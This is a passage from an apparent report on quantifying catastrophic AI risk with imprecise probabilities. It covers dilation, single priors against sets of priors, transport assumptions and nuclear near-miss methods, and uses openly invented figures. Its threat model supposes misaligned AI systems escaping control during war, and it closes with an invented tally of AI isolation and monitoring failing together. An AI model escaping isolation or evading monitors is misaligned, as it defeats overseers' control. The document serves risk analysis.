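The lower end stays at zero because some distributions in the set have t close to 0. These distributions imply that catastrophes practically never happen, so a year without one can't count against them. Only a catastrophe could, and one catastrophe in ten years would change the range to between 1/12 and 3/12.

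The model also applies to r, the chance of catastrophe when M and W both occur, if observers can tell which years those were. In the century considered earlier, the routes are independent and two such years pass without a catastrophe. With s = 2, r then lies between 0 and 0.5, and the total risk between about 0.009 and 0.019. Engineers have similarly few cases when they estimate how often one cause makes several parts of a redundant system fail. Walter, in a doctoral thesis at the University of Munich, applies Dirichlet models to those failures, using both a fixed learning parameter, the counterpart of s, and a range of values for it.

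### Independence and unknown interaction

Independence has essentially one definition when probabilities are exact, but several when they are represented by sets of distributions. These definitions distinguish knowing that two events are unrelated from not knowing whether they are related, which people often confuse.

Couso and colleagues illustrate this with two urns of ten balls each. The first has 5 red balls, 2 white ones and 3 whose colour (red or white) nobody knows. The second has 3 red, 3 white and 4 unknown. Someone takes one ball from each. The probability of red is therefore between 0.5 and 0.8 for the first urn and between 0.3 and 0.7 for the second. The probability that the two balls match depends on what we know about the draws:

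| What we know about the two draws | Probability of matching colours |
|---|---|
| Nothing about how they are related (unknown interaction) | 0 to 1 |
| The draws are independent, but someone paints the uncoloured balls afterwards by an unknown procedure | 0.21 to 0.79 |
| Seeing the first ball would not change our range for the second | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| Seeing either ball would not change our range for the other (epistemic independence) | 0.32 to 0.68 |
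| The draws are physically independent, and the urns' contents are not known to be linked (strong independence) | 0.38 to 0.62 |
| The draws are physically independent, and all seven unknown balls have the same colour | 0.50 to 0.62 |

When the interaction is unknown, the two draws may be linked. For example, someone might have numbered the balls in each urn from 1 to 10 and drawn the ball with the same number from each. The colours could then match every time or never, depending on how the balls were numbered.

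The earlier ranges for the invented example were 0.05 to 0.15 for M and 0.10 to 0.30 for W. Unknown interaction gives the same Fréchet range for q as before, 0 to 0.15. Under strong independence, q lies between 0.05 × 0.10 and 0.15 × 0.30, or 0.005 and 0.045. Couso and colleagues note that the definitions between unknown interaction and strong independence all give these same products for the probability that two events both happen. An assessor bounding q therefore doesn't need to choose among them, and only has to ask whether there are grounds for assuming any kind of independence.

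The three disagree about what those grounds could be when there are no urns and no random draws. Walley prefers epistemic independence, which holds when learning about one event would not change a person's beliefs about the other. Couso and Moral think that strong independence also applies if causally unrelated processes produce the two outcomes. Neither view justifies assuming that M and W are independent merely because nothing is known about the link. Many people think that war would affect how armies deploy AI, so the processes are causally related, and news of an escaped system would change most people's opinion about the chance of war.

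The linked urns resemble the shared cause in the race model. The draws are independent only for someone who knows the colour of the seven balls. M and W may be related in the same way if both depend on how capable AI systems become.

### Dilation

Unknown interaction has an odd consequence. In the invented example P(W) is exactly 0.20 and P(M) is exactly 0.10, while q can be anything from 0 to 0.10. Suppose the assessor now finds out whether M has occurred:

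P(W given M) = q / 0.10, which is between 0 and 1

P(W given no M) = (0.20 − q) / 0.90, which is between 0.11 and 0.22

Whichever answer she gets, an exact probability turns into a range. Larry Wasserman and Teddy Seidenfeld called this effect *dilation*. In *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (1994), they observe that it conflicts with the familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a final decision.

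For example, a contract costs $79 and pays $100 if there is no conflict. The probability of no conflict is exactly 0.80, so the expected profit is $1. A cautious assessor, who judges by the lowest expected profit her probabilities allow, accepts. If she first learns that M has occurred, the probability of no conflict could be 0, so she declines. If she first learns that M has not occurred, the probability could be as low as 0.778, which would put the expected payment below $79, so she also declines. She knows in advance that either answer will lead her to decline a contract she now thinks worth buying. By her own standard, she should therefore pay up to $1 to avoid finding out whether M has occurred.

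The two ranges are linked, however, because 0.10 × P(W given M) + 0.90 × P(W given no M) equals 0.20 in every distribution in the set. If a conflict is certain when M occurs, its probability otherwise must be about 0.11. The two bad cases that lead her to decline therefore cannot both be true, but the worst-case rule combines them by using a different value of q after each answer.

Dilation can occur here only because the assessor has not ruled out a relation between M and W. If she knew they were independent, P(W) would remain 0.20 after either answer. The wide range after news of M is correct because she has no idea how an escaped system would affect the chance of war, a question that did not arise while she was considering W alone. But making information unwelcome is a serious drawback in a model, and a single distribution avoids it.

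### The case for a single prior

Suppose the assessor settles on q = 0.05. Learning that M has happened then raises her probability of conflict from 0.20 to 0.50, and learning that it has not happened lowers it to 0.17. She has an answer to every question and no reason to avoid evidence. Choosing 0.05 took judgement, but so does choosing the marginals or the ends of a range.

Dennis Lindley, a leading Bayesian statistician of the last century, wrote in 1971 that "unidentifiability causes no real difficulties in the Bayesian approach". San Martín and González (2010) quote the remark as a famous example in a long controversy, and Gustafson also quotes it in *Concluding Thoughts*. The method needs only a *proper* prior, one whose probabilities add up to 1. Lindley added that data can be informative even about a parameter that has no effect on them, if the prior connects it to parameters that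 do.

Three possible worlds, again invented, illustrate this. A and B are the two cases compared earlier, which are indistinguishable in any catastrophe record. In C, the risks do not interact.

| World | q | IC | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.021 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.021 |
| C | 0.02 | 0 | 0.011 |

Suppose an analyst thinks the three worlds are equally likely. A century without a catastrophe is about 2.8 times as probable in world C as in A or B, so the probability of C rises from 0.33 to 0.58. The analyst has learned something about the interaction even though the record contains no data on M or W. An assessor who reported only that any interaction is possible would be ignoring this evidence.

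The philosopher Adam Elga makes a more ambitious claim. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational agent always has exact probabilities. The argument uses two bets on the same event, which the agent receives one after the other, knowing from the start that both are coming. Let the event be a conflict, and suppose that the assessor has just learned that M occurred, so that her probability of conflict ranges from 0 to 1:

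- The first bet wins $15 if there is a conflict and loses $10 if there is none.
- The second bet loses $10 if there is a conflict and wins $15 if there is none.

Anyone who takes both gains $5 whatever happens, so refusing both is foolish. A person with an exact probability never refuses both, because the first bet is favourable if the probability is above 0.4 and the second if it is below 0.6. But the assessor's range includes probabilities below 0.4 and above 0.6, so she may refuse the first bet and then the second. Elga considers various rules that might stop her from refusing both and finds none acceptable.

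Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions about sequences of decisions are too strong, and that an agent with imprecise probabilities can choose reasonably. One natural proposal is that she should compare whole plans. Refusing both bets is worse than taking both under every distribution in her set, so she should never plan to refuse both. A defender of Elga can answer that once she has refused the first bet, she only has to decide whether to take the second, and nothing in her set of distributions requires her to take it. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, offers an acceptable rule that solves Elga's puzzle, then constructs a more elaborate puzzle that is harder to solve.

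The dispute now extends to which risks to work on. A July 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, which shares the title of Elga's paper, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, uses that paper to dismiss an argument that impartial altruists have no justification for preferring any action over another. That argument depends on unsharp probabilities, because if the ranges are wide enough, any action might be better than any other.

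Elga's bets show that someone with a range of probabilities has to plan ahead, but they give much less help in choosing an exact probability. Taking both bets guarantees $5 whether the chance of conflict is 0.1 or 0.9, so the argument gives no reason to prefer one figure to the other, and a government that adopted either would pass Elga's test.

### What unlimited data leave to the prior

Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, agrees with Lindley that a proper prior always makes the analysis possible, but adds that there is "no Bayesian free lunch", because for some quantities the distribution is the same before and after seeing the data. For example, an analyst who begins by thinking world A three times as likely as world B will still put the probability of A at 75% after unlimited data reveal that the annual risk is 0.021. A colleague who began with the opposite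 odds will put it at 25%, and both will have reasoned correctly. In his passage, Lindley concedes that the distribution of the unidentified parameter, given the others, stays the same.

Gustafson (2011), in *Bayesian Inference in Partially Identified Models*, describes the general pattern. As the data grow, the analyst's beliefs about the identified quantities converge to the truth, while beliefs about the rest converge to what the prior implied about them, given those true values. The analyst is left with a distribution for the unidentified quantities that covers the range the data allow and never shrinks to a point.

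One of Gustafson's examples concerns the interaction between a gene and an exposure, such as to a chemical. Researchers want to estimate how much the exposure raises the risk of a disease in people who carry the gene. They know how often the disease occurs in carriers and non-carriers, and what share of the population is exposed, but they have no records that show gene, exposure and disease together. They assume that exposure is equally common in carriers and non-carriers, and that the gene doesn't affect the risk for unexposed people.

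Suppose that half the population is exposed and that the disease affects 20% of carriers and 10% of non-carriers. Call the unknown risk for unexposed people u. Since carriers have an average risk of 0.20, exposed carriers have a risk of 0.40 − u, and the effect of exposure on them is 0.40 − 2u. The 10% figure for non-carriers means that u is at most 0.20, so the effect is between 0 and 0.40. If the researchers start with flat priors on the three unknown risks, they will end up with a flat distribution from 0 to 0.40, even if they examine the whole population. If their priors favour weak effects, their final distribution will too.

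The interaction contrast is exactly 0.20, because exposed non-carriers have a risk of 0.20 − u, and u cancels when we subtract. The result is exact because we assume that the gene does nothing by itself and is unrelated to exposure. Someone assessing AI risk can't make either assumption and has no observed rates like the disease rates used here.

Gustafson notes, however, that two data sets can allow the same range and still lead to different distributions inside it, so the data sometimes affect more than the ends of the range. To measure this effect, he calculates how much probability density the analyst places on the true value. In the gene example, with priors that favour middling risks, using all the data instead of only the range raised the density by about 0.3%. In another example, about medical trials in which some patients ignore their assigned treatment, the gain was 2.4%. Using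 the prior's shape instead of a flat distribution over the range raised the density much more, by about 21% in the gene example. But Gustafson drew the true values from the same prior that the analyst used. The prior therefore helps a great deal if it is right, but the analyst cannot tell from the data whether it is.

*On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) treats it as reasonable for the data to locate the range and the prior to supply everything within it. That is good practice when the prior contains real knowledge, such as a biologist's experience of similar genes. But Moon and Schorfheide (2012) warn that, with enough data, the interval that a Bayesian reports as containing the truth with 90% probability normally falls inside the range that the data allow. In the gene example, the interval would be 0.02 to 0.38, which leaves out values that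 fit the data perfectly. A reader who sees only this interval may think that evidence excluded those values.

The prior has unusual influence in the study of existential risk. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 published estimates in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*. They observe that the choice of prior matters little in most sciences, because evidence keeps correcting it, but matters disproportionately where evidence is sparse. They also found that judgements can differ enormously even when the method is the same. Two analyses of the chance that laboratory research on influenza would cause a pandemic used the same simple model, multiplying the probability of an infected worker by the probability of further spread, but their results differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

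### Belief inertia

If a single prior assumes too much, the natural remedy is to admit every possible prior. Critics of imprecise probability can reply that an assessor who does this may never learn anything, even about questions that data can answer. Philosophers call this problem *belief inertia*.

Suppose the annual risk of catastrophe is either 1% or 10%, and the assessor admits every prior probability from 0 to 1 that it is 10%. A hundred years without a catastrophe are nearly 14,000 times as probable if the risk is 1%. But a prior of 1 stays at 1, and a prior close enough to 1 moves only slightly, so the range remains 0 to 1 however long the record. If the assessor excludes the most extreme priors and admits only those from 0.01 to 0.99, the assessor can learn from the record, and the upper end of the range falls below 0.01 after the same century.

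Fixing s has the same effect in the imprecise beta model. With s = 2, the upper probability falls as years pass without a catastrophe, but if s could be any positive number, s/(n + s) could be arbitrarily close to 1 for any n. The model therefore avoids inertia through an assumption that has no support in the data, as a single prior does, though its assumption is weaker.

Narrowing the range from 0 to 1 also requires accurate records. If observers have even a small chance of misrecording each outcome, the imprecise beta model's range for the true outcome goes back to 0 to 1 and stays there. One recorded occurrence of M refutes any prior concentrated on "M never happens" only if the records are perfect, because otherwise the occurrence could be a recording error. Records of whether a misaligned system was loose in a given year would surely contain errors, so an assessor would have to exclude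 the extreme priors explicitly.

Inertia is a defect when the data could settle the question. They can't distinguish world A from world B, so inertia is correct there. A single prior is just as inert on that question, though its unchanging 75% looks like a finding. This suggests using an ordinary prior where data can correct it and a set of priors only where they can't, as the econometrician Toru Kitagawa proposed in 2012. In the three-world example, the analyst would give C a probability of 1/3 and leave the split between A and B open, so the probability of A would run from 0 to 0.67. After a clean century, the probability of C is 0.58, as before, and the probability of A runs from 0 to 0.42.

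A related approach analyzes the range itself. *Bayesian inference in partially identified models* (2016), by Kline and Tamer, makes probability statements about which values the data allow, without a prior on where the truth lies among them. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) gives conditions under which such beliefs about the range, in models of people's choices, converge on the correct range as data accumulate.

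### Choosing between two safety investments

A range is useful to a government only if it comes with a rule for making decisions. Take the four assumptions from the earlier analysis, under which q lies between 0.02 and 0.05 and r between 0.08 and 0.5. The extra risk from the interaction, q × IC, is then between 0 and 0.021. Suppose the government can afford one of two programmes, with invented effects:

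- *Recovery tools* help operators to regain control of a system. They lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.04 whenever M occurs, with or without a conflict, which reduces the total risk by 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.004.
- A *firebreak* keeps AI systems away from weapons and military networks. It lowers r to 0.08, which removes the interaction and reduces the total risk by q × IC.

It could also split the money. Suppose that this achieves half of each reduction, less 0.0005 for the cost of running two programmes.

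| Option (invented example) | Reduction in risk | Total risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery tools | 0.004 | 0.007 to 0.028 |
| Firebreak | 0 to 0.021 | 0.011 |
| Split | 0.0015 to 0.012 | 0.0095 to 0.020 |

One rule is to choose the option with the best *worst-case expected value*. The highest possible total risk is 0.028 with the recovery tools, 0.020 with the split and 0.011 with the firebreak, so officials following this rule would choose the firebreak. If they applied the same rule to the reduction in risk, they would choose the recovery tools, which guarantee a reduction of 0.004, while the firebreak might achieve nothing. The answers differ because the risk without any programme is uncertain. The firebreak reduces risk most when that initial risk is highest, which favours it only when officials compare total risk. Total risk is the better measure for a government that cares about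 whether a catastrophe happens, but the rule gives great weight to the most pessimistic estimates, where the evidence is weakest.

*E-admissibility*, a rule associated with the philosopher Isaac Levi, permits any option that is best under at least one distribution in the set. The recovery tools are best if q × IC is below 0.004, and the firebreak is best if it is above, so the rule permits both. It doesn't permit the split, which is never best. Even at 0.004, the point most favourable to it, the split achieves 0.0035 while either programme alone achieves 0.004.

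*Maximality*, the rule that Walley favoured, rejects an option only if some other single option is better under every distribution. It permits all three options here, including the split, which achieves more than the recovery tools when the interaction is large and more than the firebreak when it is small. Maximality is therefore more permissive whenever there are compromises to consider. If the recovery tools and the firebreak were the only options, the rules would agree here.

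A Bayesian would get a definite answer. If all values of q and r in their ranges are equally likely and the two are unrelated, the firebreak reduces the risk by an average of 0.035 × 0.21, or about 0.0074, and is clearly better than the recovery tools. If the Bayesian expects r to average 0.15 instead of 0.29, the reduction falls to about 0.0025 and the recovery tools are better. Both priors fit the catastrophe record equally well. Either recommendation is defensible if the government knows which average for r was assumed.

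A government that accepts E-admissibility or maximality still has to spend the money, and neither rule breaks the tie between the two programmes. It could also fall into Elga's trap by starting with the recovery tools, switching to the firebreak after a year and then switching back. Each step is permissible by itself, but the government would pay for two changes and end where it began. Comparing whole plans rules out this sequence, because staying with the recovery tools throughout is better whatever q and r are. To rank the two programmes, the government needs evidence about whether q × IC is above or below 0.004.

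## When evidence from smaller events bears on catastrophes

With no catastrophes to study, the government has to look for that evidence in smaller events. *Proxy evidence* is data on events other than AI catastrophes, used to learn about interaction in catastrophes. It could come from near misses, historical disasters with more than one cause, or databases of AI incidents. A count of how often two failures coincided in such events is not, by itself, evidence about M and W. The assessor must also have reason to think that the same mechanism links the failures in both settings, know how events got into the record, and put a bound on how much the interaction can change with severity.

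### The mechanism and the record

Suppose a company's monitoring software and its backup often fail on the same day because both run on one overloaded server. The failures are dependent, but we can't learn from them whether war makes loss of control more likely. A record of hurried product releases might be more useful, if haste leads companies to skip safety tests for the same reasons in ordinary competition as in an arms race.

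Even with the right mechanism, the way events enter a record can create or hide dependence. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) give the example of two independent coin tosses. Once a witness reports that at least one coin landed tails, the results become dependent, because heads on one coin now implies tails on the other.

The distortion can be large. Suppose two independent failures have daily probabilities of 0.10 and 0.20 (invented figures). In a log that lists only days with at least one failure, they appear together only 0.28 times as often as independence predicts. Suppose instead that double failures always trigger an investigation, so the log includes every day with both failures but only one in ten of all other days. The failures then appear together 2.2 times as often as independence predicts. An assessor who knows the rules for which days are logged can correct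 for them, but AI incident records rarely come with such rules. Participants in a workshop reported by Jackson and colleagues were worried about selection effects in this data, such as developers publicising their successes but not their failures.

### Exchangeability and transportability

Lindley and Novick (1981), in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, describe inference as a step from a population to a new individual. Bruno de Finetti's idea of *exchangeability* is one way to justify this step. Events are exchangeable for a person if swapping them would not change her probabilities. For example, someone drawing marbles from a well-mixed bag considers "red, then blue" as likely as "blue, then red".

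The assessor could apply a ratio from minor events directly to catastrophes if she considered minor and severe events exchangeable. Few people would, because that means swapping the labels "minor" and "severe" would make no difference to their judgments.

Pearl and Bareinboim require less. They ask which mechanisms two settings share, and whether those are enough to infer an effect in one setting from an experiment in the other. In their main example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older. Suppose, with invented figures, that the treatment helps 10% of younger people and 30% of older people, and that older people make up half the population in Los Angeles and 80% in New York. The effect is then 20% in Los Angeles and, if each age group responds the same way in both cities, 26% in New York. An effect is *transportable*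 if researchers can calculate it for the new setting from the original experiment and observations of both settings.

Pearl and Bareinboim decide whether an effect is transportable by drawing a diagram of the causes and marking every mechanism that might differ between the settings. The data alone cannot determine where the marks belong. Suppose the researchers have no record of age and know only that language test scores differ between the cities. The scores could differ because New Yorkers learn languages earlier, in which case the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, or because the two populations differ in age, in which case the result needs adjusting.

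The New York calculation also requires a survey of New Yorkers. Nobody can survey catastrophes, so the assessor needs a cruder tool called a *transport assumption*, which is a stated limit on how far an interaction measured in one setting may differ in another. Exchangeability is the strictest transport assumption because it allows no difference. An assessor who marks every mechanism as possibly different sets no limit, and the minor events then provide no evidence about the severe ones.

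### A factor of three

Suppose, again with invented figures, that an assessor has a record of minor events involving small-scale versions of M and W. The two failures occur together twice as often as independence predicts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.7. She assumes that the ratio for severe events may differ from this by a factor of three either way:

Lowest ratio = 1.5 / 3 = 0.5

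Highest ratio = 2.7 × 3 = 8.1

Under independence q would be 0.02, so these ratios give values of q from 0.01 to 0.162. But q cannot exceed 0.10, the probability of M, so the ratio cannot be above 5. Before she looked at the minor events, the range for q was 0 to 0.10. It is now 0.01 to 0.10.

The result depends on the factor she chooses:

| Factor allowed (invented example) | Ratio for severe events | q | Total risk if r is 0.58 |
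|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no difference) | 1.5 to 2.7 | 0.03 to 0.054 | 0.026 to 0.038 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 to 4.05 | 0.02 to 0.081 | 0.021 to 0.0515 |
| 3 | 0.5 to 5 (capped) | 0.01 to 0.10 | 0.016 to 0.061 |
| 10 | 0.15 to 5 (capped) | 0.003 to 0.10 | 0.0125 to 0.061 |

The proxy lowers the upper end only if the factor is below about 1.85, and it rules out negative dependence only if the factor is at most 1.5. Even with no allowance for severity, the range for the total includes the government's threshold of 0.03.

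Collecting more minor events would hardly help, because nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from extrapolating from minor events to severe ones. Even if the ratio for minor events were known to be exactly 2, the ratio for severe events could differ from it by a factor of three in either direction. It could then be anywhere from 0.67 to 6, and q would lie between 0.013 and 0.10.

The ratio also measures only how often the routes coincide. If nothing is known about r, a factor of three leaves the total in its original range of 0.003 to 0.103. To learn about r, the assessor would need to compare the harm when both failures occurred with the harm from each alone, and to make a separate transport assumption for that comparison.

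Economists use a similar factor to apply trial results in new places. Nie, Imbens and Wager (2021), in *Covariate Balancing Sensitivity Analysis for Extrapolating Randomized Trials across Locations*, consider two cities that may differ in ways nobody measured, such as education. They assume that, among people who look alike in the data, no unmeasured type is more than Γ times as common in one city as in the other, and then calculate the largest and smallest effects this allows. They recommend reporting results for a wide range of Γ and having experts judge which values are realistic. *Sensitivity analysis for transportability in multi-study, multi-outcome settings* (2023) explains that this judgment is necessary because the observed data generally cannot determine such limits.

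Conclusions can be fragile even when the evidence comes from similar cases. *Combining BART and Principal Stratification to estimate the effect of intermediate variables* (2024) uses the method of Nie and colleagues to study how family planning affects women's employment. The lower limit of its estimate would fall below zero if Γ exceeded about 2 in Nigeria or 1.4 in Senegal. These values are not directly comparable with the factor of three, because Γ limits differences between populations rather than between ratios. Still, two groups of women seem much more alike than minor faults and catastrophes do.

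### Discounting outside data

A Bayesian can give the minor events less weight instead of widening the interval around them. The usual tool is the *power prior*, which Ibrahim and Chen introduced in 2000. If θ is the unknown quantity, the prior is

prior(θ) ∝ (probability of the old data given θ)^a0 × initial prior(θ)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and a0 is a number from 0 to 1. As *The scale transformed power prior for use with historical data* (2021) explains, setting a0 to 0 discards the old data, and setting it to 1 gives them the same weight as current data. With a0 at 0.1, a hundred old events count as ten.

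In the invented example, suppose the evidence about the logarithm of the ratio follows a bell curve and the initial prior is flat. An a0 of 0.25 then widens the interval from 1.5–2.7 to about 1.1–3.6. Widening it to 0.5–8.1, as the factor of three does, requires an a0 of about 0.045, at which a hundred minor events count as fewer than five.

With a hundred times as many minor events and a0 still at 0.045, the power prior's interval would shrink to about 1.8–2.3, while the factor of three would still allow at least 0.67 to 6. A fixed a0 treats the difference between minor and severe events as noise that averages out, but that difference may be a constant bias. An analyst who uses a power prior here should therefore lower a0 as minor events accumulate.

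Statisticians have developed many ways to choose a0. *ANPP* (2024) describes some that set it by how well the old data agree with the new. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) derives a best value, which is 1 when the old data are fully compatible with the new. There are no new data on catastrophes to compare with the old, so a0 is as much a judgment as the factor of three.

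### The argument from scale

Critics can object to any fixed factor by arguing that severe events differ in kind from minor ones. A company's own engineers deal with a small fault, while a large one may bring in governments with the power to shut systems down. Spare staff and backup equipment can cover two small failures, but two large ones would exhaust them. A hostile state may ignore a brief outage but attack during a long one. Jackson and colleagues raise the related problem that most current risk models describe a single moment, although defenders adapt and attackers change tactics, sometimes within hours.

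Of these changes, emergency powers could stop one failure from leading to another, while exhausted reserves and opportunistic enemies would make failures coincide more often. A large enough factor can cover both possibilities, but the minor events don't show how large it has to be.

Many minor events can also add up to a severe one. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) discusses the Grok chatbot, which at its peak generated about 6,700 non-consensual deepfake images an hour. The paper suggests that each image might score 2 or 3 for severity, while the pattern as a whole reaches 4 or 5. A record that scores each event separately would contain thousands of minor events and no severe one.

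Even without any change in the mechanism, a ratio can vary greatly with severity. Suppose that the sizes of two failures follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5, and that we raise the level at which a failure counts as severe:

| How often each failure exceeds the level | Chance that one does, given that the other does | Ratio to independence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 10 | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| 1 time in 100 | 0.13 | 13 |
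| 1 time in 1,000 | 0.05 | 54 |

Dependence weakens when measured by the conditional probability, which falls, but strengthens when measured by the ratio, which rises. An assessor who measured the ratio at the first level and allowed for a factor of three would expect at most 9.7 at the second level, which is too low. The allowance must therefore reflect both how much rarer severe events are and how different they are.

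In this example the conditional probability eventually falls to zero, which statisticians call *asymptotic independence*. Under *asymptotic dependence* it levels off above zero, so the most extreme failures still tend to coincide. According to *Rank-based Estimation under Asymptotic Dependence and Independence, with Applications to Spatial Extremes* (2020), there is growing evidence that both patterns matter in practice. Bell-curve models underestimate how often extremes coincide if the extremes are asymptotically dependent, according to *A Nonparametric Method for Producing Isolines of Bivariate Exceedance Probabilities* (2017).

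The argument from scale is a good reason to distrust a small factor, but it doesn't justify ignoring minor events. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", because a list of what might go wrong looks prudent while an explicit assumption invites criticism. A critic who thinks reserves run out in severe events can mark that mechanism and say how much it might raise the ratio. The assessor can then widen the allowance upwards, though this changes nothing in the example because the upper end is already at its cap. The critic would have to argue that severe failures coincide less often to lower the bottom of the range.

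### Testing a mechanism at several levels of severity

Critics and assessors can use data to settle part of this dispute if the same mechanism operates at several levels of severity. Safety researchers have tested a related idea, the *common cause hypothesis*, which H. W. Heinrich proposed in 1931. It holds that serious accidents, minor accidents and accidents without injury have the same causes.

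Wright (2002), in *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents*, examined 240 incidents at one railway company, of which 17 caused death or injury, 25 caused damage and 198 were near misses. Wright assigned causes to each incident from a list of 21 and compared each cause's share of the total across the three levels of severity. Only three causes differed significantly: errors of knowledge, training and procedures. Wright concluded that the hypothesis had "qualified support". Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf (2007), in *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents*, later studied trains that passed red signals on Dutch railways and found the same patterns of causes in accidents and near misses.

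The British result allows more variation than it seems to. Technical causes made up about 5% of the causes in fatal and injury incidents and about 14% in near misses. Wright had set a strict threshold for significance to avoid false alarms across several comparisons, and this nearly threefold difference did not meet it. A strict threshold suits someone looking for differences, but an assessor who wants to rely on similarity needs to guard against missing real ones. Investigators had also examined the serious incidents more deeply, which could have created or hidden differences.

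Wright's comparison also concerns how often each cause appears, while q depends on how often two causes occur together. Thoroman, Salmon and Goode (2020), in *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses*, come closer by asking whether similar networks of factors contribute to near misses and accidents.

A direct test would be to measure the ratio at each level of severity. Suppose, with invented figures, that it changes by a factor of at most 1.25 from minor to moderate events, and again from moderate to serious ones. If the pattern continues, the assessor should allow for a further change by a factor of about 1.6 if catastrophes are two steps beyond serious events, or about 3 if they are five steps beyond. The assessor still has to assume that the ratio doesn't change suddenly beyond the most serious events in the record, for example because reserves run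 out.

AI researchers have little data of this kind. Of the 210 safety benchmarks surveyed in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), only 36 distinguish levels of harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for where they set the boundaries between levels.

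## Near misses as evidence

There have also been too few serious reactor accidents to estimate risk by counting them, so nuclear regulators have spent decades learning from *near misses*, in which some safeguards fail but the worst outcome does not follow. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has analysed such events systematically since 1979, and engineers use similar records to estimate how often safeguards fail together.

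### Precursors to core damage

Staff in the NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme read the event reports that US nuclear plants have to submit and estimate how likely each event was to end in *core damage*, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and starts to break up. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page describes two measures. If something disturbed the plant, such as a loss of power from the grid, staff calculate the *conditional core damage probability*, the chance of core damage given the disturbance and whatever failed with it. If equipment was out of order for a time but no disturbance occurred, they calculate how much this raised the probability of core damage over that period.

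Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant loses grid power and can run its cooling pumps from either of two diesel generators. The first generator fails, the second starts, and nothing worse happens. The analysts treat the first generator as failed but give the second its usual chance of failing, because it might not have started. If that chance is 0.02, and operators would then have had a 0.03 chance of not restoring power in time,

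Conditional core damage probability = 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.0006

The NRC calls an event a precursor if either measure is at least one in a million, an important precursor at one in 10,000, and a significant precursor at one in 1,000. The invented event would be an important precursor. For disturbances, the lowest threshold can be higher, because staff compare the event with a standard fault at the same plant. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant in March 2024 had a conditional probability of about 6 in a million, but Waterford's threshold was 18 in a million, so the fire did not count as a precursor.

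According to the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025), nuclear plants submitted 165 reports in 2024. Staff screened out 141, analysed the other 24 and found nine precursors. A tenth came from an inspection. There were 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began, but the overall rate showed no significant trend.

Two of those 74 events, both losses of grid power, account for about 65% of the combined risk. Simply counting precursors would give every event equal weight, even though the other 72 together contributed about half as much risk as these two.

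The staff also look for periods when two safeguards were out of action at once, which they call "windowed" events. They count planned maintenance as an outage, because a pump that engineers have taken apart can't cool a reactor. At Watts Bar in May 2024, an operator mistakenly closed a valve on one cooling system while the other was down for maintenance, leaving the plant without either for four minutes. The NRC rated the risk very low. A worse overlap occurred at South Texas in 1993, when a diesel generator and a feedwater pump failed while another generator was out for maintenance.

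These calculations start from failures that really happened, but they take the chances of the remaining failures from a computer model of the plant. The result therefore depends heavily on how likely the second generator is to fail when the first one has failed.

### How engineers measure common causes

The figure of 0.02 for the second generator assumes that the two fail independently. They may not, since both might have the same faulty part or have had the same careless mechanic. Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when a shared cause disables two or more components, and they usually measure it with the *alpha-factor method*. For a group of identical components, they count the events in which one failed, two failed, and so on:

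α_k = (events in which exactly k components failed) / (all failure events)

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a record of paired generators contains 95 events in which one failed and 5 in which both failed from a shared cause. Then α_1 is 0.95 and α_2 is 0.05. The record contains 95 + 2 × 5 = 105 failures of individual generators, 10 of them in events where both failed. So when one generator fails, the chance that the same cause also disabled the other is 10/105, or about 0.095.

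If each generator fails to start in 2% of attempts, both fail from a shared cause in 0.02 × 0.095 = 0.0019 of attempts, nearly five times the 0.0004 expected if the failures were independent. In the earlier event, replacing 0.02 with 0.095 raises the conditional core damage probability from 0.0006 to about 0.0029, which changes the event's classification from an important precursor to a significant one.

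Partial failures also contribute to these counts. Suppose contaminated fuel stops one generator, and its twin, which has the same fuel, starts but runs badly. An analyst who thinks the twin had a 50% chance of failing in a real emergency can record the event as half a single failure and half a double failure. The alpha factors therefore include near misses, weighted by how likely the analyst thinks they were to become full failures.

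Idaho National Laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates* lists current values calculated from data up to 2020. It breaks some estimates down by cause, with separate groups for design, environment, human error and faults inside a component. For components that have rarely failed, analysts can start from the general figures in the laboratory's *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* and update them with whatever failures they have. The shortage of data is a larger problem for Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors, because there are few of them and they contain many components that other reactors lack. Analysts there have used a Bayesian method to combine the sparse record with outside data, which requires judging how similar the components are.

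An alpha factor measures dependence, so it corresponds to q in the invented AI example and not to the interaction contrast (IC). Engineers estimate the danger of both generators failing by calculating how quickly a reactor heats up without cooling and how long operators have to act, but nobody can make a similar calculation for what an uncontrolled AI system would do during a war.

### Six failures in twenty cases

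AI companies could start with the same kind of count. Suppose, with invented figures, that their records contain 20 cases in which a system's isolation from the internet failed. In 6 of them the software that monitors the system failed as well, whereas in general it fails in 5% of cases:

Ratio to independence = (6/20) / 0.05 = 6

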